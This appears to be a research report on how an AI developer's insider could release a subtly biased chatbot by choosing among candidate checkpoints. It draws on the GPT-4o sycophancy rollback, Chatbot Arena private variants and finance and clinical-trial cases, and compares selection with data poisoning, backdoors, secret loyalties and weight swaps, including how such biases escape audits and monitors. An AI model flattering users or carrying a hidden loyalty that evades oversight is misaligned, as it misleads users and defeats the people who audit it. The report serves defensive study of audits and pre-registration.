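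These comparisons involved different companies' models, and nobody used them to choose a checkpoint. But the same decisions arise when a team compares its own candidates, where the margins are often smaller. An insider whose preferred candidate is half a point behind could look for a principled reason to drop some questions or change the settings. If the reason is sound, as it was for the Chinese characters, colleagues would have to ask why anyone had looked for it. Reporting both results, as these two teams did, removes much of the insider's advantage because readers can see that the ranking depends on that decision.

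### How a flattering model passed OpenAI's review

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each update, staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into a single model. Separate tests do not show how the changes will interact. Ten optional changes allow 1,024 combinations, so a team can test only a few, and somebody has to decide which changes to include.

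The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the model more sycophantic.

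The combined model then generally did well on automated tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it.

Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had no specific instruction to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

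The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts had a vague concern. It launched the update, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

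The A/B test missed the problem and also tended to favor a model that had learned to please users, because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used as a reward in training. This is a real example of a trait that comes with better scores. An employee who privately wanted a more flattering model, perhaps to increase usage, could have argued for the launch with the same evidence that OpenAI relied on, though nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone did.

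The case is also only partly about selection. The training signals produced the sycophancy, and OpenAI then released the update to the public. OpenAI describes the launch decision as a choice between releasing the update and withholding it, and does not mention rival versions of the finished update. The episode shows that a trait can pass review when nobody tests for it, but not how much someone could achieve by choosing between near-equivalent candidates.

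OpenAI noticed the problem quickly because sycophancy appears in ordinary conversations on almost any subject, and this change was large enough for people to notice. A subtler trait might have lasted much longer. Two days of monitoring general feedback would probably not reveal the three-point shift in company recommendations from the hypothetical release.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that concerns about personality, reliability, hallucination or deception would be able to block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and that volunteers would try some models before general release. The company admitted that it had not announced the April update properly because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and explain their known limitations.

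These changes would help prevent a repeat of the mistake. Their effect on biased selection is less clear, because a sycophancy test does not detect brand preference. Giving more weight to testers' impressions might have stopped the April update, but it would also give a dishonest tester more influence. Such a tester could oppose a candidate by saying it "feels off", and colleagues would have no measurement to check that claim against.

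The account has the usual weaknesses of a company's report on its own mistake. OpenAI published it on 2 May, days after the rollback, and described its explanation of the cause as preliminary. It gave no scores from the tests or the A/B experiment, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the case for launching was.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard gave some developers a way to compare candidates out of public view. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with score A beats a model with score B with probability

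P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

ignoring ties. A lead of 38 points corresponds to winning about 55% of the votes.

Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025 and counted the unreleased models that each developer had entered under other names. They found 27 from Meta, all in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that the Arena had probably told only some developers that they could enter unreleased models this way.

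Developers did not have to publish the scores of these private variants, so they could test many and reveal only the best. Nothing guaranteed that customers would get the version on the leaderboard. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed provider that tested 27 variants before making a single model public, which ranked second.

Publishing only the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the variants are identical, because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two copies of Aya-Vision-8B in the Arena without telling its organizers that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

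They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection, and each did slightly better than the other on some of the company's tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097 on the Arena, with nine other models in between.

The margins of error on the four scores ranged from 18 to 29 points. If these are 95% confidence intervals, two scores in the second pair would have to differ by about 34 points to be distinguishable, so the 38-point gap is probably real, though it only narrowly exceeds that threshold. One pair of models is weak evidence, particularly since the researchers chose the pair strategically. Still, it shows how two candidates that score similarly on a developer's own tests can differ more clearly on something those tests do not measure. Here that was visitors' preferences, but it could equally be a trait that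 an insider cares about.

Singh and colleagues also simulated testing more variants, but their figures do not agree. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. By the best-of-N formula, scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first result and 27 for the second. A more cautious estimate uses the identical copies, which each had a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the best of 27 identical variants would be expected to score about 22 points above their true level. Real differences between the variants would raise the top score further.

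The study does not prove that Meta published its highest-scoring variant, because the researchers could not see the private scores. A high final score could also have other causes, such as training on visitors' requests, which a developer collects more of with each additional variant. When the Cohere team went from one variant to three, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

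The evidence that other companies did the same is more circumstantial. Google took first place on the leaderboard on 14 November 2024 with an experimental Gemini model, lost it to an OpenAI model on 20 November, and regained it a day later with another experimental Gemini. Singh and colleagues argue that nobody develops a new model that quickly, so Google was probably testing several versions at once. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and, as they disclose, has its own models on the leaderboard. Others work at universities or at the Allen Institute for AI.

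If Meta did choose its public entry this way, it was apparently aiming for a high rank, which is not a secret preference. But the selection was hidden, because a visitor to the site saw one score and could not know whether it was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27. An insider would be deceiving colleagues as well as the public, but could also make use of unpublished attempts. They could enter a favoured candidate more than once and show colleagues only the best result. Two identical copies scored 17 points apart, so a second attempt can change which of two close candidates appears to lead.

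Choosing by votes may also bring in traits that nobody intended. OpenAI found that people's feedback can favour agreeable answers, and Arena scores come from people's votes. The highest-scoring variant could therefore be more flattering than the others, although Singh and colleagues did not test for this. An honest team could then release a more sycophantic model for an apparently neutral reason.

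Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its launch. They asked the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three per developer at a time. With three identical variants, luck would add about 9 points to the best score instead of 22. Publishing all the scores would let readers correct for the remaining luck. But it would not reveal candidates that a developer rejected before submitting anything, and an insider with influence over the shortlist could act then.

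## Cases from finance and science where a defensible choice served a hidden interest

Developers' documents rarely record why someone chose one candidate over another. In finance and medical research, investigators have sometimes had more evidence, because they could compare a choice with private emails or with a plan filed before the results came in.

### A model change that halved the reported risk

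JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In 2012 some of its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on the losses in March 2013, and part of its report concerns a model that the office had replaced in January 2012.

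The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. JPMorgan used a 95% confidence level, so a VaR of $100 million meant the office should lose more than that on only about one day in twenty. In January the traders' positions pushed the office over its own VaR limit of $95 million and helped push the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days in a row. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, even though the office had not halved its positions.

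The traders had an interest in the lower figure because it ended the breach and left them room to keep or enlarge their positions. The bank had also told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. But the staff who wanted the change also argued on technical grounds that the old model overstated the risk, and that the new one was closer to the method of JPMorgan's investment bank and to new international rules on bank capital.

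The bank's model reviewers accepted these reasons and approved the change. JPMorgan's own inquiry, published in January 2013, found that they had required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's predictions with the gains and losses that followed. The model also ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the spreadsheet would give 4.8% (0.2/4.2) instead of 9.5% (0.2/2.1). The inquiry concluded that this error probably halved the calculated volatility and lowered the VaR.

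The spreadsheet error and the wish for a lower number are separate matters. Nobody has shown that the wrong formula was deliberate, and a correct model could still have served the traders' interest. Reviewers could have found the mistake by checking the spreadsheet, but that would not have shown them why the office wanted a new model that month.

In mid-January, while the breach was under way, staff emailed senior managers that a new model was coming and would cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. The emails show that people expected and welcomed the reduction, but not that they knew the model was wrong. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also received notice of the breach and the forecast but questioned neither at the time.

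People inside the bank therefore knew about the change, but JPMorgan did not mention the new model to investors in April when it reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office. On 10 May, as losses grew, the bank returned to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The losses led investigators to the emails and recorded telephone calls. If the trades had made money, the technical reasons for the change might well have gone unchallenged.

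### Twenty-nine teams and one set of football data

A suspicious pattern of choices is hard to recognise without knowing how much honest experts differ. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data on 2,053 professional footballers and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The median odds ratio the teams reported was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest.

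The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position, weight or league, and each combination is debatable. For example, defenders may commit more fouls, so a team has good reason to adjust for position if it wants to know whether referees treat similar players differently, but not if it only wants to compare the two groups.

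The full range overstates the disagreement. The two highest estimates were extremely uncertain, and the confidence interval for one ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Fifteen of the 29 estimates were between 1.21 and 1.39, and no team found a significant difference in the opposite direction. Still, someone who wanted to report "no significant effect" could have picked any of nine analyses that qualified teams had put forward in good faith.

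Silberzahn and colleagues then looked for characteristics of the teams that would explain the spread. The more expert teams did not converge on one answer. The teams' ratings of the quality of one another's analyses did not explain the differences either, so a reviewer who judged each analysis on its merits would have had little basis for singling out the unusual results. The team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data correlated only weakly with their findings (0.14). With so few teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.49, so a moderate influence is possible.

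### A dispute over whether politics shaped the results

A larger experiment of the same kind seemed at first to show such an influence. In it, 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before they began, the 158 researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026) analysed the teams' 1,253 statistical models in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*.

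Teams that favoured tougher immigration laws found a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare in 11.9% of their models and a significant positive effect in 3.7%. For teams that favoured more relaxed laws, the figures were 2.8% and 5.9%. The difference between the two groups' average estimates was small in the raw data. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines, experience and team size, it was as large as the gap between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all estimates. They traced about two-thirds of this difference to combinations of five design decisions. Other researchers in the experiment reviewed the models without knowing whose they were, and on average gave lower marks to teams at both political extremes than to moderate ones.

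That would be strong evidence that people can steer a result through ordinary technical choices, intentionally or not. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reanalysed the data in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* and found that the result depended on a coding error. The error had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the result. With the error corrected, the association was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured and weighted the results as Breznau and his colleagues had done in an earlier paper on the same experiment. Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*.

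In this case the researchers had stated their views in advance, and the organisers had a record of every model. An auditor at an AI developer would rarely have this much information. Yet specialists still disagree about whether the researchers' views affected the results, and their disagreement is itself about which statistical choices are defensible.

### Clinical trials that changed their outcomes

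Medical researchers have a more direct check on selective choices. Before a trial starts, they are supposed to list in a public register which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, and to name one or more of these as primary. Without such a list, a team could measure many things and report whichever came out well. If a treatment does nothing and a trial tests 12 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is

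1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers reported the outcomes they had specified before their trials began. They compared all 67 trial reports that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the protocols or register entries from before the trials. The reports correctly presented 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes, which averaged 12 per trial. Researchers also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, or 5.4 per trial. They declared only 13.7% of all the outcomes they added.

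Researchers can have good reason to change the outcome a trial measures, for instance if a test turns out to be unreliable. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted any openly declared change as correct reporting, without judging the reasons. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that called for a correction. Goldacre and colleagues made no claim about motives, and their count doesn't show whether the discrepancies came from carelessness or a wish for better results.

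The direction of the changes is more revealing. Goldacre and colleagues cite a systematic review that included eight studies of direction. Changes favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials, and the reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate because they could not see every outcome the researchers had measured. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a study of stroke trials in which papers with negative findings tended to omit planned outcomes and papers with positive findings tended to add new ones. Carelessness alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. However, the pattern appears only across many trials, so no single trial proves anything about its authors.

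Each trial took between one and seven hours to check against an old list of outcomes, without access to emails or a confession. A reader who had only the finished paper would have seen relevant outcomes and no sign that the original ones were different.

### How much registration changed

Two comparisons suggest that fixing a plan in advance can greatly change what researchers report. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study's plan, before anyone has results. Researchers found support for their first hypothesis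 in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of registration. Medical care and trial methods also changed around 2000, and good new heart treatments may have become harder to find. Psychologists may choose the Registered Report format for ideas they doubt. Journals' preference for positive results also explains part of the second gap, since an accepted plan guarantees publication whatever the result. The differences are so large that registration seems likely to have had some effect, but its size is unknown.

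Registration is also easy to weaken. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023) followed 292 trials at German university hospitals through every version of their register entries. In 55% of them, the researchers changed a primary outcome after the study had started, and in 23% the change was major. In 14% of the trials, all the changes were in earlier versions, and the latest version matched the published paper. Someone who compared only those two documents would have concluded that the researchers had kept to their plan.

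Most of those hidden changes were minor, and minor changes are easy to defend. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024), a study of digestive and liver disease trials, 76 of 285 trials had a major discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. The most common was a change in when the outcome was measured, which a team can usually justify on medical grounds. Researchers often give no explanation for a change. According to *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* (2023), researchers changed the primary outcome in 19 of 87 register entries for early COVID-19 trials and justified the change in print in only eight cases.

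Finding a discrepancy does not guarantee action. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials to the journal that had published it. The five journals published 23 of the letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five had publicly endorsed the reporting standard that the letters cited. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report.

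Filing a plan in advance also does not make it neutral. Each of the 29 research teams in the football study could have registered its analysis before seeing the data, and they would still have reached different answers. Registration stops people from choosing a rule after they know the result, so it works against an insider only if the insider cannot predict which rule will favour the trait.

### Where a chatbot differs from a risk model

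At JPMorgan, everyone knew the traders wanted one particular number to be lower, and the bank's internal limits showed when they needed it to fall. A chatbot has no equivalent number to check. An insider might want it to favour a company, a politician or a particular view of one lawsuit, so an auditor who does not know the insider's aim does not know what to measure.

This weakens the evidence from repeated choices, which was so useful in the clinical trials. Suppose a team chooses among ten unrelated candidates at each of three releases and pays no attention to how often they recommend a certain company. The chance that it picks the most company-friendly candidate all three times is 1 in 1,000, so an auditor who already suspected that company would have reason to investigate. But an auditor who tested 1,000 unrelated traits should expect one of them to show the same pattern by chance. The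 search for a hidden motive then has the same flaw as a trial that reports whichever outcome was favorable. The auditor would need to test the suspected trait again at a later release, and few developers make comparable releases often enough for that to be quick.

Readers of published research can also see which result is favoured. Someone reading a drug trial can see that the paper makes the drug look good and can guess who benefits. When a developer chooses a checkpoint for a biased trait, the release notes give scores for coding or mathematics but not for that trait.

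A biased chatbot also might not cause anything like the trading losses that led investigators to JPMorgan's files. If it recommends one company in 53% of answers instead of 50%, competitors lose some sales and have no obvious way to learn why. The developer's files might also contain less evidence. JPMorgan's staff wrote freely about the lower VaR because their managers wanted it too, whereas an insider with a private aim has to hide it from colleagues and would have little reason to mention it in an email. Computing logs could be more informative than the correspondence because they may record the insider's private tests.

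## How threat analyses bear on whether an insider would use this route

Besides choosing among finished candidates, an insider could give users a biased model by tampering with the training data or altering the weights afterwards. Security researchers have written threat analyses of tampering with data and weights, judging who might attempt it, how, and with what chance of success. These analyses rely on expert judgement because there are very few known attacks to check them against.

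### What the experts expect insiders to do

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They describe three kinds of subversion. The mildest is a broad ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party on political questions. Another is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. They worry most about a sophisticated secret loyalty, where a model plots on someone's behalf without needing a trigger. They judge that existing models cannot yet do this but near-future models might.

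Threat analyses rank poisoned training data as the main route. Outsiders can plant text on public websites and hope that a developer trains on it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, and could then bypass the model's safety rules. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who may also know how the company filters its data.

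Banerjee and Aarne consider direct tampering with weights a lower priority because it is easier to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise raises the model's error above the level in the training logs. A careful edit that left the test scores unchanged would be harder to spot than these crude forms of damage.

Threat analyses give more weight to swaps, in which an attacker trains a biased model separately and replaces the real one with it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough note, suggests that a swap could be much easier than sophisticated poisoning. The author suspects that frontier companies do not reliably prevent swaps.

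Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely attackers and rate insiders "moderately likely". They single out executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly with data and weights and attract less attention.

None of these routes involves choosing among models that colleagues trained honestly. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications, and choosing a model does not modify it. A model could therefore fully meet their definition even if someone chose it for release because of a hidden preference.

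Forethought's note and the published summary of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which Kwon and nine co-authors released in May 2026, do not discuss selection either. The summary defines a secretly loyal model as one that someone "intentionally caused" to advance a particular actor's interests, which seems to exclude a preference that arose by chance. The definition in the abstract of a related conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, requires only that the model advance the actor's interests and that nobody disclose this. A model chosen because it happened to favour one company could meet that definition.

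The omission is only weak evidence that selection is unimportant, because these researchers mainly worry about catastrophes such as coups and compromised military systems, and selection is a poor way to cause one. They also work closely together, so their analyses are not independent. Banerjee is one of Kwon's co-authors, and several of the others are thanked in Forethought's note.

Privacy researchers have paid more attention to the choice of checkpoint. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tested how well a program could infer a sensitive fact about people from a model's internal data. The program was right 20.6% of the time with one checkpoint and 22.8% with a later one from the same training run, compared with about 20% for random guessing. The paper therefore treats checkpoint choice as part of deployment, but it focuses on accidental leakage rather than deliberate misuse by an insider.

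### How selection compares with tampering

Experiments show that an insider could achieve more by changing the training than by choosing among checkpoints. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, finetuned three models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would help one politician. In new test conversations, the models did this in about 70% of the cases where they were meant to, in at most 2.5% of cases where the user lacked those views, and in at most 1% where a different politician stood to benefit. In ordinary conversations they behaved almost exactly as before.

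Poisoning can also produce a large general bias. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), poisoning raised a measure of bias about Muslims by 22 to 35 points in three models, while scores for other religious groups moved by at most 5. Choosing the best of ten candidates in the hypothetical release gained much less, about 3 points, though the comparison is rough because the scales differ.

The table compares the routes in general terms.

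| | Biased selection | Poisoned training data | Edited or swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of effect | Usually small, limited by how much candidates differ | Large in experiments | Potentially large |
| Precision | Low, because each candidate comes with all its other traits | High in experiments | High if the attacker trains the replacement |
| Access needed | Influence over the choice and a way to test candidates | None for public data, usually an insider for post-training data | Ability to change stored or deployed weights |
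| Traces left | Possibly private tests, and rejected candidates for comparison | The poisoned examples and records of who added them | Weights that differ from the approved checkpoint |
| Explanation if questioned | An ordinary technical reason, which may be partly true | Difficult once someone identifies the examples | Difficult for a secret change |

The last two rows show selection's main advantage for an insider, which is that choosing among honest candidates leaves no poisoned examples in the training data. Lamerton and Roger's models were hard to expose by questioning them. Auditors who did not know which politician was involved never detected the loyalty, and even when they knew, the best method succeeded in only 17% of attempts. The poisoning was easier to detect in the training data. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, an AI monitor gave its highest level of concern to seven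 of 100 sampled conversations, five of which were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, the monitor flagged three, one of which was poisoned. These numbers are small, but one suspicious example can be enough to start an investigation.

This advantage shrinks if poisoners learn to hide their data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. An insider who could do this would have less reason to rely on selection, which has only a small effect. However, the poisoned file would still exist, and a better detector might expose it years later.

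Banerjee and Aarne also point out that auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out foul play. If an insider chose a biased checkpoint from the run, even a perfect reproduction would only confirm that the run produced it.

The insider could also give a normal-sounding reason for choosing a particular checkpoint. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the term "seed hacking" for choosing lucky seeds to make a research method look better than it is. It also raises the obvious defence for a product, "why not pick the seed that yields the best model?", since users only get one model. The paper rejects this defence for systems whose privacy guarantee depends on a random seed, but most release decisions involve no such guarantee.

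If someone found the insider's private tests, the insider might say they were a routine check for bias. That explanation would be plausible if the insider had shared the results, but much less so if the insider had kept them secret and then argued for the most biased candidate.

### Would repeated prompting reveal the bias?

Banerjee and Aarne consider broad ideological bias the least worrying kind of subversion because it shows up everywhere. They argue that an evaluator can find it by asking the model many questions on politically sensitive topics. This argument is convincing for a large bias on a subject evaluators thought to test, but less so for a bias no larger than the normal differences between candidates.

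In the hypothetical release, candidates named a company in 50% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the insider's choice named it in 53.1%. About 2,000 independent questions would usually be enough to distinguish 53.1% from 50%. The harder problem is deciding whether 53.1% is suspicious. If the test has a standard error of s points, the chosen model's distance from the average, measured against the variation expected among honest models, is

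z = 3.1/√(2² + s²).

With 2,000 questions, the measurement error s is 1.1 and z is about 1.4. Unlimited questions would reduce s to zero but raise z only to about 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96, because the 2 points of real variation between candidates would remain. A poisoned model that had moved by 22 points would have a z above 9 with 2,000 questions.

The evaluator must also choose the right subject to test, because an honestly chosen model would by chance lean at least this far towards about 60 of every 1,000 companies.

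A fixed standard of neutrality would make the task easier. If a developer required that a model's treatment of two political parties differ by no more than 2 points, a candidate that favored one party by 5 points would fail, even if such leans were common among the candidates. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as neutral, even in politics. Neutrality is even harder to define for product recommendations, because a company with better products should be recommended more often.

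Comparison with other models can mislead too. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor full details of the loyalty, their smallest model showed it in 40% of audits, while the unmodified original gave answers that looked loyal in 70%. They got a clearer result with the 7-billion-parameter model by repeating a test with other politicians' names. The model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the chosen politician and 4–8% for the others. An auditor could swap the names of rival companies in the same way. This might show that a model favours one company, but not whether anyone chose the model for that reason.

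Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a similar idea, an imagined attack in which a poisoned coding model adds security flaws at a rate within "the normal range" for AI-written software. They treat this range as cover for a backdoor, but it would hide a small ideological or commercial bias just as well.

### Is the gain worth the risk?

Selection is most attractive to an insider who has a modest aim and strongly wants to avoid getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that people motivated by money would attack a model's integrity, for example by biasing its financial advice and trading on the result, because the work is difficult and the returns are small. Selecting a biased checkpoint takes far less skill, so difficulty would deter them less, although the returns may still be small.

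The legal risk may also be lower. Banerjee and Aarne expect insiders to fear prosecution, but say that US computer-crime law is untested against employees who misuse legitimate access to subvert a model. A prosecutor would probably find it even harder to charge someone who only recommended one of the company's own models. The employer could still dismiss that person for lying about the reason for the recommendation.

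An insider who selects among checkpoints can only use biases that the candidates happen to have, and the next release could undo even that small gain. Selection is close to useless for someone who wants a hidden trigger or a precise loyalty.

Even a 3-point shift could still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users, because it would affect many purchases or political conversations. Checkpoint selection is therefore a plausible way to introduce a slight, broad bias, but not to cause the disasters that dominate the threat analyses.

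An insider could also combine checkpoint selection with tampering. Someone who had secretly biased one candidate would still need colleagues to release it, and could give the same ordinary reasons for choosing it. *Distill to Detect* (2026) treats the choice of checkpoint as part of an attack in which the attacker has already trained a bias into the model.

### Who could act alone

Releasing a model usually involves several people, which some analysts would count as protection, but how much it protects depends on what those people examine. Reviewers who check only coding and safety scores may approve a checkpoint chosen for its bias without noticing, while one colleague who measures that bias could expose the choice.

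An engineer who prepares the shortlist can have more influence than the executive who makes the final choice. In the hypothetical release, shortlisting the three most company-friendly candidates alone gains 2.1 of the possible 3.1 points. An executive who picks the most company-friendly of three candidates shortlisted without regard to that trait gains only 1.7 points. The engineer can also run private tests more easily and may decide which training runs to continue.

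An evaluator could instead influence the choice of scoring rule. The three Soofi candidates showed that reasonable scoring rules can produce different winners. If three rules each favoured a different candidate, an evaluator who knew which candidate had the trait could argue for the rule that favoured it. The expected gain is again 1.7 points, because the evaluator is in effect choosing among three models. The tests would look normal, because measuring traits is part of an evaluator's job. The risk for the evaluator is that colleagues may ask why the rule changed after the scores came in.

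If there are few candidates to choose from, executives can ask for more, reopen a decision or overrule the staff. They can also cite commercial reasons that nobody below them can dispute. But few executives run evaluations themselves, so they would need a subordinate or an AI agent to find the candidate they wanted.

AI agents are changing this division of work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior staff and committees still make the most consequential release decisions, but that agents now create test material and filter, summarize and analyse the results. Agents also lead 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. An insider who instructs these agents could shape a shortlist without persuading a colleague to help. The instructions would probably remain in the company's logs, but people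 might never read them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated at most one in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions for review.

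## Which rules and procedures would limit or expose a biased choice

### What an auditor can see

An auditor who suspects a biased choice can examine only what the developer provides. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou and colleagues consider four levels of access and ask whether, at each level, the auditor would catch a developer who had edited a model's weights, or one who had searched through honestly trained models for one that suited their purpose.

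| What the auditor receives | Edited weights | Biased selection |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and the model's outputs | Passes, because a vague description can cover the edit | Passes, because the developer can justify a search in general terms |
| The above, plus the chance to query the model | Passes, because answers do not reveal an edit | Passes, because the chosen model answers consistently |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught, because the code leads to the unedited model | Passes, because the data and code reproduce the chosen model |
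| The above, plus a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught, because the model must come from the plan |

A registered plan helps because the team wrote it before anyone knew which rule would favour which candidate.

Chou and colleagues assume that developers rely on vague wording rather than outright lies, since false statements can bring severe penalties. An insider could truthfully write that the team compared several versions and kept a strong one.

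The table has no row for an auditor who also receives the rejected candidates. That auditor could check whether the released model stands out from them, even without a plan.

### What existing rules require

Chou and colleagues also looked for rules that already require a registered plan. They used a language model to search for texts, starting from existing compilations, then read and classified the results themselves. Their final set contains 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, plus 11 court rulings, across ten settings that include credit scoring, hiring tools, insurance, forensic DNA software and banks' internal risk models.

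All ten settings require some documentation. In most, a regulator or court may ask to test the model, and most allow requests or orders for the training data or code. None requires pre-registration, though researchers sometimes do it voluntarily, so by the reasoning in the table, biased selection could pass an audit in all ten. The search may have missed some texts. Outside these settings, Chou and colleagues found a precedent in the US rules that require drug companies to register the statistical analysis of a trial.

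None of the ten settings is specifically about companies that develop general-purpose models. Newer laws for those companies deal mainly with catastrophic harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. A developer can publish a framework and report incidents without recording which candidate checkpoints it rejected. An auditor who checks a company against its framework would examine the choice of checkpoint only if the framework mentioned it.

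The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a form on which developers explain how and why they made key design choices in training. The choice of a final checkpoint could count as one. But an insider could satisfy the form by giving a technical reason, and the form covers the released model rather than the rejected candidates.

### A selection rule fixed in advance

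A developer could adopt pre-registration without waiting for a law. Before the final scores exist, the team would write down the candidate runs and checkpoints, the tests used to choose among them, the weight of each test, the largest score gap that counts as a tie, and the rule for breaking ties. It would then file the plan where nobody can change it unnoticed. Kroll proposed a similar commitment for automated decisions in 2015 and called it "procedural regularity".

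Requiring the evaluator to argue for a scoring rule before the candidates exist would stop them from picking among rules after seeing the results, which was worth about 1.7 points in the hypothetical release. The expected gain from choosing the rule would then be zero, unless something about the rule predicts the trait.

A plan can be too loose to help. Suppose it lists the runs and requires the team to release a model within half a point of the best. The insider can still choose the most company-friendly of the ten candidates that pass, gain the full 3.1 points, and show an auditor that the release followed the plan. The last row of the table is therefore right only if the plan picks a single winner or breaks ties by a method that nobody controls.

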